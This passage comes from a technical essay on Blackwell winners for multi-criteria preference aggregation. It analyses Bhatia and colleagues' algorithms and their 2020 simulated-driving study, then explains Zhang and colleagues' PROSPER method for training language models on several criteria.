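Linear programming also handles other targets with flat faces, such as the driving example's requirement of a total of at least 0.9, as long as distance is measured by the largest shortfall. For curved targets and most other distances, Bhatia and colleagues use the fact that v is convex whenever the target is convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps ends up near the minimum. They describe two such methods, which require different information about the target. Both work on the estimated tensor, so extra rounds take more computing time but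 need no further answers from judges.

The first is a zeroth-order method, which uses only values of v, not its slopes. It relies on an oracle, a subroutine that takes a score vector and returns its distance from the target. In each round, it moves the current mixture slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, computes v at both points, and estimates the slope from the difference. It then shifts probability to reduce v. The output is the average of the mixtures from all rounds. With the largest-shortfall distance, the excess after T rounds is at most of order √(d log²d / T), so an excess of ε takes about d log²d/ε² rounds. Each round measures the distance against every comparator, so the total is about d² log²d/ε² oracle calls.

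The second is a first-order method, which computes the slope directly. It needs a stronger oracle that returns the nearest point of the target as well as the distance. A round with the usual straight-line distance goes as follows:

1. Find the comparator against which the current mixture is farthest from the target.
2. Find the nearest point of the target. The gap between that point and the score vector shows which criteria fall short and by how much.
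3. Multiply the probability of each object by a factor that is larger the better the object scores against that comparator on those criteria.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

In the example with two cycles, suppose the method starts from equal probabilities and the target is one half on both criteria. The mixture scores lowest against B on criterion 2, at 0.4. On that criterion, A, B and C score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 against B. After an update with a step size of one half, their probabilities are about 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29, and the mixture's lowest score rises from 0.400 to 0.418. That lowest score is now against A on criterion 1, so the next round shifts probability from B to C.

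After T rounds, the excess of the average mixture is at most √k × √(2 log d / T) for the straight-line distance. With five objects and five criteria, this bound falls to ε = 0.1 after about 1,600 rounds. The number of rounds now grows only with the logarithm of d, but the method needs the stronger oracle.

The guarantee covers a family of smooth norms that excludes both the largest shortfall and the sum of shortfalls. A designer who wants to use the largest shortfall with a curved target can approximate it with one of these norms. For five criteria, the 20th root of the sum of the shortfalls' 20th powers exceeds the largest shortfall by at most about 8 per cent.

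One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked how an algorithm would access the target set. The researchers replied that a designer could describe the target by a finite number of half-spaces, each expressing one trade-off, and conceded that for general convex sets the distance might be hard to compute. When the target is described by half-spaces and distance is measured by the largest shortfall, the linear program already finds the winner, so the iterative methods matter mainly for curved targets whose nearest point is easy to find.

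For long lists, even the linear program can become slow. Game solvers then multiply the payoff matrix by mixtures, and each product gives a mixture's scores against all of the opponent's moves. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) reduced the number of products needed to about ε^(−8/9), the first improvement in many years. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) reports that a later method is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It also notes that the number of products never needs to exceed the smaller dimension of the matrix, because that many products reveal the whole matrix. Five products are therefore enough for five cars, and these results are relevant only when there are very many objects.

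### Choosing which comparisons to make

Two reviewers objected to the assumption that questions come at random. The researchers replied that it fits studies, including their own, in which every participant fills in a questionnaire containing all the comparisons. They added that the method tolerates unequal sampling as long as every question has some chance of coming up. Unequal sampling can multiply the number of answers needed by as much as the ratio between the chances of the most and least likely questions, for example by ten if one comes up ten times as often as the other. Dudík and colleagues give another reason for fixing the questions in advance: large companies often lack the infrastructure to adjust them as answers arrive.

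A learner who can choose each question based on earlier answers should need fewer questions, since most questions concern objects that turn out not to matter. Bhatia and colleagues left this case to future work. Research on active learning with several criteria, both before and since, has mostly aimed to find Pareto-optimal options instead.

Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, consider a learner who tries one option at a time and sees its reward on every objective. They measure failure by how far the chosen options are from being Pareto-optimal, and prove that by this measure several objectives are no harder than one. Their algorithm finds the objective with the clearest leader and commits to that option, which is usually Pareto-optimal. This shortcut does not work for finding a Blackwell winner, because with the two objects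 that split the criteria, it would settle on one of them instead of the even mixture.

*Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset* (Audiffren and Ralaivola, 2016) presents a method that learns from pairwise comparisons. Its example is recommending films to new users, where a documentary and a horror film may not be comparable. The paper models a contest between incomparable options as a fair coin toss, so the learner cannot tell incomparable options from nearly equal ones. To separate the two cases, the method uses decoys, which are deliberately degraded versions of the options, such as the same film at a lower resolution. If film X is better than film Y, it will clearly beat Y's decoy, but if the two are incomparable, it will only tie with the decoy. Decoys are unnecessary if users compare the options on each criterion separately, because a 90 to 10 split on comfort and a 10 to 90 split on speed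 for the same pair already show that the criteria conflict. The method also assumes that the options are partially ordered, which excludes cycles, and it returns a set of options without specifying how to mix them.

Work on the von Neumann winner carries over much better. Dudík and colleagues use sparring, proposed by Ailon and colleagues in 2014, in which two copies of a learning algorithm choose which two objects to compare. One copy picks the first object, the other picks the second, and each earns a reward when its object wins. Each copy shifts towards objects that have done well. After enough rounds, the average of the first copy's mixtures is close to a von Neumann winner, as measured by excess distance. Sparring takes about d/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, while comparing random pairs takes about d²/ε², because each copy only has to learn how its d objects do against the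 other copy's current mixture, not every entry of the matrix.

The enlarged game extends this to several criteria. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, note that two such learners can find an approximate equilibrium of any noisy zero-sum game after about (r + s)/ε² samples, where r and s are the numbers of moves of the two players. For a box target, the first learner names an object and the second names a comparator and a criterion, so r is d and s is dk. A judge answers the question they have jointly posed. The total is then about d(k + 1)/ε² answers. With five criteria and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two approaches compare as follows:

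| Number of objects | Random questions, d²k/ε² | Sparring, d(k + 1)/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,500 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 5,000,000 | 60,000 |

This does not conflict with the lower bound of Bhatia and colleagues, which applies only to questions chosen at random. The extension also covers the target in the driving example that requires a total of at least 0.9. The critic may then name the total instead of a criterion, in which case a coin toss decides whether the judge compares the cars on comfort or speed.

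The worst-case rate for sparring cannot be improved, but many games are easier than the worst case. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both learners use a suitable algorithm, the main part of the error eventually depends on how many moves the equilibrium uses and hardly at all on how many are available. In the search-engine data, no von Neumann winner used more than five ranking methods. If a list of 100 objects had a single winner that used five of them, the number 200 in the worst-case bound would fall to 8 for long runs. The result also applies to games in which the players have different moves, such as the enlarged game.

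The fastest methods for finding a single winner are harder to transfer. Maiti and colleagues give a nearly optimal method for finding a Condorcet winner, and more generally a pair of single moves that form an equilibrium, but they assume that either player would do strictly worse by switching to another move. This assumption fails in the enlarged game even when one object beats every rival on all criteria, because that object ties with itself on each criterion, which gives the critic k equally good moves.

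Jiang and Zhang instead solve a linear program repeatedly as the answers arrive. Their method first drops moves whose removal barely changes the program's value, then concentrates on the rest. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in other methods, and it allows for several equilibria. But ε here limits only the bias, the error that would remain after averaging many independent runs, so a single run can be further off. The number of samples also grows with d²k, as it does for random questions, because the method starts by sampling every entry.

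Sparring has a drawback for a designer who is unsure about the target. The learners ask mostly about the rivals and criteria that could make the mixture miss the current target, so the answers may be of little use for evaluating mixtures that a different target would favour. Asking at random takes more questions, but the designer can reuse the answers for every target they try.

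## The driving study of 2020 and what its data show

Bhatia and colleagues tested the Blackwell winner on people in a single study, using simulated cars and participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group compared five driving policies. A second group compared those policies with two Blackwell winners, which were mixtures of policies computed from the first group's answers. Participants preferred one of these mixtures to the policy that had won the ordinary comparisons, and Bhatia and colleagues took this as support for their method. But their results are harder to interpret than this suggests, because the preferred mixture did much better than their own model predicts.

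### Five policies and five questions

Each policy repeatedly plans six steps ahead and picks the actions that score best on its own reward formula. The formulas give the cars different characters:

- A keeps to the right-hand lane and drives slowly.
- B keeps to the left-hand lane and drives as fast as possible.
- C is cautious, avoids collisions and moves forward.
- D steers towards other cars and obstacles.
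- E prefers the centre lane and gets ahead of other cars when it can.

Each policy drove for 20 time steps on an empty road, 80 on a road with cones and 80 on a road with other cars. Participants watched overhead animations of two policies. They said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, so a high score on any criterion is favourable. They also answered a sixth question, about which car they would choose to take them to their destination.

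Each of the 50 people in the first group compared all ten pairs. On the overall question, 75 per cent of the answers favoured C over A, 70 per cent favoured it over B, 61 per cent over E and 57 per cent over D. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, and so also the von Neumann winner. Bhatia and colleagues also merged the five criteria using nine sets of weights, and C won under all nine. They had fixed six of the sets in advance and derived three from the answers, including one from participants' own ratings of how much each criterion mattered.

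The nine weightings therefore produce only one competitor for the Blackwell winner. C beats B only 11 per cent of the time on quickness, its one serious weakness, but about 69 per cent of the time on each of the other four criteria. If those four share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes C only when quickness has about a third of the total weight. None of the seven weightings with published values gives quickness more than 0.30.

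### What the two targets asked for

Bhatia and colleagues fixed two target sets before collecting any answers. S1 is a box with a higher minimum for collision risk, which was meant to favour safe policies. S2 has a minimum of 0.25 on every criterion and requires the scores for aggression and collision risk to sum to at least 0.9. The table compares the minimums with the lowest scores that C and E each get against any of the five policies.

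| Criterion | Minimum in S1 | Minimum in S2 | Lowest score of C | Lowest score of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| More predictable | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Quicker | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| More conservative | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Less likely to collide | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

C misses both targets, and only because of quickness. Using the largest-shortfall distance, Bhatia and colleagues computed a Blackwell winner for each target:

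| Mixture | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, for S1 | 9% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 31% |
| R2, for S2 | 1% | 1% | 31% | 2% | 65% |

The last column of the first table shows that E's distance from S1 is zero. E therefore meets S1 by itself and is a Blackwell winner for that target, though the paper does not mention this. R1 is also a winner, as is every mixture of E and R1. The optimisation software returned R1, one of these many winners. If it had returned E instead, the study would have tested a single policy that the first group had already ranked below C.

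S2 is harder to meet. Against C, E scores 0.43 on both aggression and collision risk, a total of 0.86. Each score would have to be 0.02 higher for the total to reach 0.9. Adding some C to the mixture helps, because C ties with itself, and R2's total against C is about 0.902. But C is slow, and R2's score for quickness against B is only 0.252, just above the minimum. A mixture of only C and E meets S2 when C's share is between about 29 and 33 per cent.

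The data are too coarse for such fine distinctions. With 50 answers, every percentage would be even, but the published ones include 41 and 57. Every entry for the original five policies fits a total of 44 answers, so the published results seem to leave out a few participants. With 44 answers, one person's answer changes an entry by 0.023. If two more people had judged E less aggressive than C, E alone would have met S2 as well.

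### One mixture won and the other lost

The 41 people in the second group compared R1 and R2 with each of the original policies. On the overall question, 29 of them (71 per cent) preferred C to R1, and 27 (66 per cent) preferred R2 to C.

The probability that 27 or more of the 41 people would choose R2 if they had no preference between R2 and C is 0.0298. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that the study supported both of their hypotheses, that some target set gives a Blackwell winner that outperforms the overall von Neumann winner and that Blackwell winners for targets fixed in advance outperform the weighted combinations.

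Bhatia and colleagues tested two mixtures, however, and would have counted a win by either as a success. The usual correction for two tests doubles the p-value for R2's win to about 0.06, above the conventional limit of 0.05. R1's loss is statistically clearer, since a result at least that bad would have a probability of about 0.006 if people were indifferent. R1 also came from a target fixed in advance, so its loss counts against the second hypothesis unless that hypothesis requires only one good target. One of their reviewers noted that whether the method beat the von Neumann winner depended on the choice of target.

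R2 did not clearly beat every single policy either. Against E, which makes up most of it, R2 won 21 of 41 overall judgements.

### The model predicts that R2 should lose

Per-criterion linearity, the assumption that a mixture's score is the weighted average of its policies' scores, gives a prediction for each mixture. Bhatia and colleagues do not compare these predictions with the second group's answers, but their published matrices contain everything needed for the calculation. For R2 against C on aggression, the predicted score is

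0.01 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.43 = 0.451.

The same calculation for the other questions gives these scores against C:

| Question | R2 predicted | R2 observed | R1 predicted | R1 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| More predictable | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Quicker | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| More conservative | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
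| Less likely to collide | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

C beats E on all five criteria, with scores between 0.57 and 0.61. R2 is mostly E, and most of the rest is C, so the model predicts that R2 loses to C on every criterion, but R2 won on four of the five.

No other mixture of the five policies could have produced these results under the model, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of its policies' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. On conservativeness, D does best against C, with 0.52, but R2 scored 0.71. R2 also scored higher than any mixture could on aggression, predictability and collision risk.

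Bhatia and colleagues expected linearity to fail on the overall question but to hold on each criterion. The overall score was 0.24 above the linear prediction, but the scores for conservativeness and aggression were also above it, by 0.27 and 0.21. The data therefore give little support to the explanation that linearity holds on each criterion and R2 won by balancing strengths and weaknesses across them.

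R1 departed from the model in a different way, being much quicker than predicted but worse on every other criterion. Based on the first group's numbers, it should have met S1, but in the second group's answers it fell 0.10 below the minimum for conservativeness and 0.08 below the minimums for aggression and collision risk.

### Possible explanations

The most likely explanation is the way the cars carried out the mixtures. The simulated car drew a new policy every 18 time steps instead of drawing one for the whole ride. An 80-step run therefore had five draws, the last lasting eight steps. R2 had about a 12 per cent chance of drawing the same policy all five times. In most runs, viewers would have seen a car that switched between E's opportunism and C's caution, with each policy taking over wherever the other had left the car. This driving differs from both C and E, so their separate scores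 need not predict how people will judge it.

The redraws may also explain R1. B, the fast policy, has a probability of 15 per cent in R1, so a lottery with one draw per ride would produce a fast ride about one time in seven. With five draws, B appears at least once in 56 per cent of runs. A single fast stretch may be enough for viewers to call the whole ride quick and aggressive. Bhatia and colleagues told a reviewer that they had set the interval at 18 steps, three times the planning horizon, so that the car's behaviour would vary over a run without disrupting its planning.

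Another possible explanation is that the second group had different tastes. Bhatia and colleagues could not ensure that the same people took part in both phases. To keep the groups similar, they recruited only in the United States and started both phases at the same time on the same day of the week. The published results include no pair of policies judged by both groups, so they offer no direct measure of how far the groups differed. But a simple change of opinion about C and E does not fit the data, because the same people gave C results at least as good as E's on every criterion against R1, but worse results on every criterion except quickness against R2.

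Chance probably explains some of the gap. With 41 judges, a score has a standard error of about 0.08, and the predictions are also uncertain because they come from the small first group. When both uncertainties are included, the gap is about three standard errors on conservativeness, slightly more than two on aggression, and less than two on predictability and collision risk.

These standard errors reflect only differences between participants. Bhatia and colleagues recorded five runs of each mixture on each road, so everyone in the second group judged the outcomes of the same few random draws. If R2 happened to perform better than usual in those recordings, recruiting more participants would not have corrected for it.

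The quality of the answers is also uncertain. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers have answered less consistently and attentively since 2015. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 workers and found that those the platform certifies as high performers almost never missed attention checks. Bhatia and colleagues randomised the order of the comparisons and required participants to explain their choices, but they mention neither attention checks nor certified workers. Random answers would pull scores towards one half, so carelessness alone would not explain a score of 0.71.

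### What about 2,500 answers can establish

Fifty people answering five criterion questions about ten pairs give 2,500 answers, or 2,200 if only 44 people count. The worst-case error rate for the plug-in method, √(d²k/n), is then

√(25 × 5 / 2,500) ≈ 0.22,

before constants and logarithms. Including those makes the guarantee meaningless here. With 50 answers to each question, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence only that every entry is within about 0.28 of the truth, so the excess distance could be as large as 0.55. But no mixture can be more than 0.4 from S1, since its highest minimum is 0.4. The earlier calculation for five objects and five criteria required 1,520 participants to keep the excess below 0.1. The actual errors are probably much smaller than these bounds, but the study cannot rely on the theorem to show that R1 and R2 are close to the true winners.

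The study also offers only weak evidence of cyclic preferences. On conservativeness, A beat D with a share of 0.57, D beat C with 0.52 and C beat A with 0.55. If each share comes from 44 answers, D beat C by 23 to 21, and one changed answer would have made that a tie and removed the cycle. Each share has a standard error of about 0.08, so all three are within one standard error of one half. The three shares sum to 1.64, well below the limit of 2 in Regenwetter and colleagues' test, so a group of people who each had a consistent ranking could have produced them.

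Collision risk has a similar cycle, in which A beats B with 0.52, B beats E with 0.55 and E beats A with 0.57. The cycle does not affect the winner on that criterion, because C beats the other four.

### The reviewers' criticisms and the missing replication

All four NeurIPS reviewers of Bhatia and colleagues' paper wanted a larger or more detailed study. They objected to the single setting, the small number of policies and the lack of reasons for the chosen weights and targets. In reply, the researchers acknowledged that the study was small but argued that it already captured varied behaviour, citing the clear overall ranking and the cycle on conservativeness. They added that the statistical test supported their hypotheses despite the sample size, and that they knew of no existing benchmark for this kind of problem.

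The sample is not unusually small for research on robot preferences. *CRED* (2026), which tests a way of choosing informative questions about robot behaviour, recruited 25 people for its user study. But each of them took part in every condition, so the study did not have to compare different groups of people.

One reviewer also thought that the criteria overlapped too much, since less aggressive cars are likely to have fewer collisions and quicker cars are likely to be less conservative. The reviewer suggested more varied criteria, such as the colour, size, energy consumption and power of a car someone might buy. The published matrices support the general concern. On nine of the ten pairs of original policies, the scores for aggression and conservativeness differ by at most 0.07, so participants seem to have treated the two almost as the same question. Such overlap makes the evidence look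 broader than it is, and R2's wins over C on aggression and conservativeness may well be one result counted twice.

The researchers promised to release anonymised data and to test how sensitive the results were to the weights and target sets. The 2021 version of their paper contains no link to the data and no such test.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with human judges. Zhang and colleagues tested a related concept in 2026, but their judges were language models comparing written answers, so their results cannot show how people judge a car that changes its driving style. A replication could distinguish between the explanations for R2's success by having one group of people compare C, E and two versions of the mixture. One version would draw a policy once per ride, and the other would redraw every 18 steps. If only the second version beat C, that would suggest R2 succeeded because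 it switched policies during the ride.

Researchers could also look for suitable existing data. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses 3,850 evaluations by 374 people of 101 solutions to nine challenges, with separate scores for feasibility, novelty and overall quality. Where one person scored several solutions to the same challenge, the scores imply pairwise preferences on each criterion. The scores could also show how people combine criteria into an overall judgement, but researchers would still have to show people a mixture to test it.

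## The 2026 version for language models: an opponent kept near a reference policy

The driving study had only five policies, so people could compare every pair. A language model chooses its answer from all the texts it could write. If it picks each word or part of a word from 100,000 possibilities, there are 10^100 texts that are only 20 pieces long. The methods of Bhatia and colleagues cannot handle that many objects, because they need data on every pair and store a probability for each object. Even sparring needs more comparisons as the number of objects grows.

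For a given prompt, a language model is a mixture over texts, which researchers call a policy. Nobody can list all its probabilities, but a computer can draw texts from it and calculate the probability of any particular text. A second language model can act as judge and estimate how likely one text is to beat another on a given criterion. Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of the Blackwell winner so that these operations, which take little compute, are enough to train a model towards it. They call their version the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner and the training method PROSPER.

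### Self-play on one criterion

Training a language model on comparisons usually starts with a reward model, which gives each text a score. The language model then learns to write texts with high scores. Since scores cannot represent a cycle, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to a prompt over another. They then trained the language model towards the von Neumann winner of those predictions.

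In one of their examples, the preferences of three groups of people together form a cycle over three responses. Training on a reward model leads to one response every time if the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, and to a different one every time if it is slightly larger. The von Neumann winner gives each response a probability of about one third in both cases.

The Nash-MD algorithm penalises both players for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. In each round, the policy learns to beat a blend of itself and the reference. When there are few enough possible responses to store a probability for each, the policy converges to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. In a test on summarising texts, training against some blends worked better than training against only the current policy or only the reference.

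In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved that training towards a von Neumann winner takes only one policy, even though the game has two players. The game is the same for both players, so if they start with the same policy, they make the same updates and remain identical. One policy can therefore play against itself. It produces several outputs, a judge compares them, and each output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As in sparring, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches a von Neumann winner. The experiments used control tasks, not language models.

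With several criteria, this symmetry disappears, because the critic chooses a criterion as well as a rival. A policy playing against itself also scores one half on every criterion, so self-play doesn't show which criterion the policy is weak on. In the two-object example, object 1 ties with itself on both criteria, although object 2 always beats it on the second.

### A penalty on the comparator

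The definition of Zhang and colleagues has three players. The first chooses a policy π. The second sees it and chooses weights w(j) for the criteria of each prompt. These criteria can differ in number and content, so a request for a joke and a question about tax law need not share any. The third player chooses the comparator π′. The second and third players both try to make the policy's weighted score low, but the third pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref. The policy then solves

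max over π of min over w of min over π′ of the average over prompts of [ Σ w(j) p(π, π′; j) + β KL(π′, π_ref) ].

Any policy that reaches this maximum is a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. V(π) is the lowest value that the other two players can force on π. It is an average over prompts, so a good result on one prompt can make up for a bad result on another. Criteria within a single prompt cannot offset each other in this way.

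KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π′, π_ref) = Σ π′(y) log( π′(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all texts y. It is zero when the two policies are the same and infinite if π′ uses a text that π_ref never produces. A comparator that keeps only the strongest hundredth of the reference's answers has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.1 it pays a penalty of 0.46, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the policy's score by more than that.

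When the reference policy is uniform, a small divergence from it means high entropy, the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. This explains the name. The penalty here applies only to the comparator, whereas Munos and colleagues penalised both players. The comparators stay near the reference, but the trained policy may move away from it, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the winner as comparing favourably with policies in "its local neighborhood".

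They give two reasons for the penalty besides convenience. Searching all possible comparators is not feasible for large models, and a critic free to choose both the criterion and the comparator might make every policy look bad, even if some are clearly better than others.

### How β changes the answer

The two-object example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the reference policy and π both choose each object half the time. If the critic chooses the first criterion, π scores 1/4 against object 1 and 3/4 against object 2, so the comparator puts more weight on object 1, and β determines how much more. The second criterion gives the same values with the objects swapped.

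| β | Comparator's probability of object 1 | Policy's score against it | V, including the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| very large | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When β is close to zero, the opponent is unconstrained and V is the original definition's guarantee of 1/4. When β is very large, the opponent is the reference policy. The policy being evaluated is equally good in every row, so a value near one half may only mean that the opponent was weak.

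With a uniform reference, the even mixture is the winner for every β. With another reference, the winner itself changes. Suppose the reference policy chooses object 1 nine times out of ten:

| β | Winner's probability of object 1 | Its score against object 2 on the second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.05 |
| very large | 90% | 0.05 |

For large β, the winner matches the reference, because any other mixture would score below one half against the reference on one of the criteria. At β = 1, the winner's value is 0.49, although its score against object 2 on the second criterion is only 0.05. If the reference gave object 2 zero probability, the winner would be object 1 alone for every β, because no comparator with a finite penalty could include object 2.

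The reference can also remove the winner's immunity to clones. With a uniform reference and β = 1, adding a copy of object 1 raises the winner's total probability on object 1 and its copy from 50 to 66 per cent. The winner stays immune only if the reference divides object 1's original probability between it and its copy.

The unreliability of preference models is a good reason to let the answer depend on a reference. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) studies preference models that are unreliable for texts unlike their training data. A cautious designer might let an adversary choose any preferences consistent with the data. In the paper's example, response 1 always beats response 2, but nobody has compared either with response 3. The adversary can pick response 3 as the comparator and assume that it beats response 1, or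 pick response 1 and assume that it beats response 3. The cautious policy therefore gives response 3 a probability of one half, although nothing is known about it. This is the two-object example again, with two possible opinions in place of two criteria. If the comparator is limited to responses that people have compared, the policy chooses response 1.

A penalty for moving away from the reference has a similar effect if the judge is more reliable on the kind of text the reference produces. The penalty makes less sense when the conflict between criteria is real. In the two-object example, object 2 really is better on the second criterion, but the penalty hides this because the reference rarely chooses object 2.

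### Which Blackwell winners it covers

Zhang and colleagues write that their concept generalises the Blackwell winner of Bhatia and colleagues. The new concept allows criteria to vary between prompts, but it covers only one kind of target. If the reference gives every object some probability, letting β go to zero recovers the Blackwell winner for a box target whose threshold is the same on every criterion and at least one half, with distance measured by the largest shortfall. The two targets in the driving study would not qualify, because neither was a box with equal thresholds.

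Unequal thresholds would be easy to add. The critic could subtract each criterion's threshold from the policy's score on that criterion before picking the lowest, and the rest of the method would work as before. Curved targets are harder because the method relies on the worst case being a single criterion.

### From three players to one

Training three players against each other would be slow and unstable, but the penalty makes two of them unnecessary. Take a single prompt, fix the policy and the weights, and let s(y′) be the policy's weighted score against a text y′. The best comparator is then

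π′(y′) = π_ref(y′) exp(−s(y′)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(−s(y′)/β) over texts drawn from the reference, and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula increases the probability of texts against which the policy does badly. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, it never makes a text more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference does, which is 2.7 times for β = 1 and about 22,000 times for β = 0.1.

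To check that this comparator is the best, take any other comparator π″. A little algebra shows that its score and penalty together equal

−β log Z + β KL(π″, π′).

The second term is never negative and is zero only when π″ equals π′, so the minimum total is −β log Z. Gupta and colleagues used the same formula to remove the comparator from their game, in which the third player chooses a preference model instead of criterion weights.

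Next, we can remove the player who chooses the weights. For any fixed comparator, the weighted score is linear in the weights. The lowest of many linear functions is concave, which means that its value at an average of two points is at least the average of its values there. A concave function reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of possible weights, where all the weight is on one criterion. We can therefore compute −β log Z for each criterion separately and take the lowest value. In the linear program for the original Blackwell winner, the critic's best plan mixed several criteria only because that critic had to commit without seeing the policy.

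What remains is to choose π so that the average over prompts of

min over j of [ −β log Z(j) ]

is as high as possible, where Z(j) is calculated from the scores on criterion j alone. This function is concave in π for the same reason as before, since the score against a fixed comparator on a fixed criterion is linear in π. Small steps uphill therefore lead to the maximum, just as the iterative methods for the 2020 definition lead down to the minimum. The derivation never swaps the order of play between the policy and its opponents, so it does not matter that the minimax theorem fails for several criteria.

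### How PROSPER trains the policy

To increase V, the method needs the slope of V, g(z), which measures how much V would gain from making a text z more likely. This slope is the probability that, on the worst criterion, z beats a text drawn from the best comparator.

The ideal update is a step of mirror descent, which multiplies each text's probability by exp(η g(z)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The first-order method of Bhatia and colleagues does much the same for a short list of objects. For a language model, the rescaling would require a sum over all texts. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, avoid this by comparing two texts for the same prompt. The rescaling factor is the same for both, so it cancels, and the new policy must satisfy

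(1/η) [ log( π_new(z)/π(z) ) − log( π_new(z′)/π(z′) ) ] = g(z) − g(z′).

Their method replaces g with a reward. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the squared difference between the two sides over many pairs. If the two sides matched for every pair, the update would be exactly a step of mirror descent.

PROSPER starts from the reference policy. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw M texts from the current policy and M from the reference. Draw one further text from each, z and z′.
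2. Have the judge compare each of the policy's M texts with each of the reference's M texts on every criterion. Estimate −β log Z(j) from the results and pick the criterion where it is lowest.
3. Have the judge compare z and z′ with the M reference texts on that criterion. Average the win rates, giving more weight to reference texts against which the policy did badly in step 2. The averages are estimates of g(z) and g(z′).
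4. Fit the new policy to the differences g(z) − g(z′) by regression.

With five criteria and M = 2, this takes 24 judgements per prompt, however many texts are possible.

In the two-object example, the policy can start at the winner and still keep moving back and forth. The example uses a uniform reference, β = 1, η = 0.2 and exact values of g. The policy starts at the even mixture, which is the winner and where the criteria tie. If the tie goes to the first criterion, object 1 wins 69 per cent of the time against the comparator and object 2 wins 19 per cent. The update raises object 1's probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent. That makes the second criterion the worse one, and the next update brings the probability back to 50 per cent, where the cycle repeats.

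The estimates in steps 2 and 3 are a weak point. With M = 1, the only reference text gets all the weight whatever β is, so the method trains the policy to beat the reference. Zhang and colleagues used M = 2, so the estimated comparator can shift weight only between two reference texts. If the reference writes an especially strong answer once in a thousand attempts, that answer appears in about one pair in 500, and no choice of β can train the policy against it more often. Their list of training settings omits the value of β.

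Gupta and colleagues had already pointed out that small samples give biased slopes here because the formula takes the logarithm of an average. They replaced −β log Z with an upper bound that is easier to estimate, and in practice trained the policy against an average of its own earlier versions. However, maximising an upper bound is not the same as maximising the original function. PROSPER keeps the original function, so its slopes are still biased.

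### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that after T rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way, π̂, satisfies

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ O( √(1/T) + √(Cε) ),

where π\* is a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner and the O hides factors that do not depend on T, C or ε. The result closely follows the one that Gao and colleagues proved for REBEL, and rests on two conditions:

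- The regression must succeed in every round. For pairs with one text from the current policy and one from the reference, the average squared difference between the two sides of the regression equation must be at most ε.
- The reference must cover the winner. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio π\*(y)/π_ref(y) over all prompts and texts, and the bound is useless if the winner writes texts that the reference never would.

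The theorem's guarantee applies to the best policy of the run, which may not be the last. The proof bounds the average gap over all rounds, so at least one policy must do as well as the average, but the proof does not identify which. Because V is concave, picking one of the saved policies at random for each answer would also meet the bound, but this requires storing them all. Nash-MD has a stronger guarantee in this respect because its last policy converges, although its proof covers only one criterion and policies that store a separate probability for each response.

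For real language models, the bound is informative only after a very large number of rounds. In the detailed proof, its first term is 2A√(log N / T), where T is the number of rounds, N is the number of possible texts, and A, which limits the size of the updates, is roughly 1. For texts of 2,048 tokens with 100,000 choices for each, log N is about 23,600. V always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out until T exceeds about 94,000, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained each model for two rounds.

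That proof also assumes that training starts from a uniform distribution over all texts, while PROSPER starts from the reference. The argument works for any starting policy π_0 if KL(π\*, π_0) replaces log N. When π_0 is the reference, this divergence is at most log C, which will usually be far smaller than log N.

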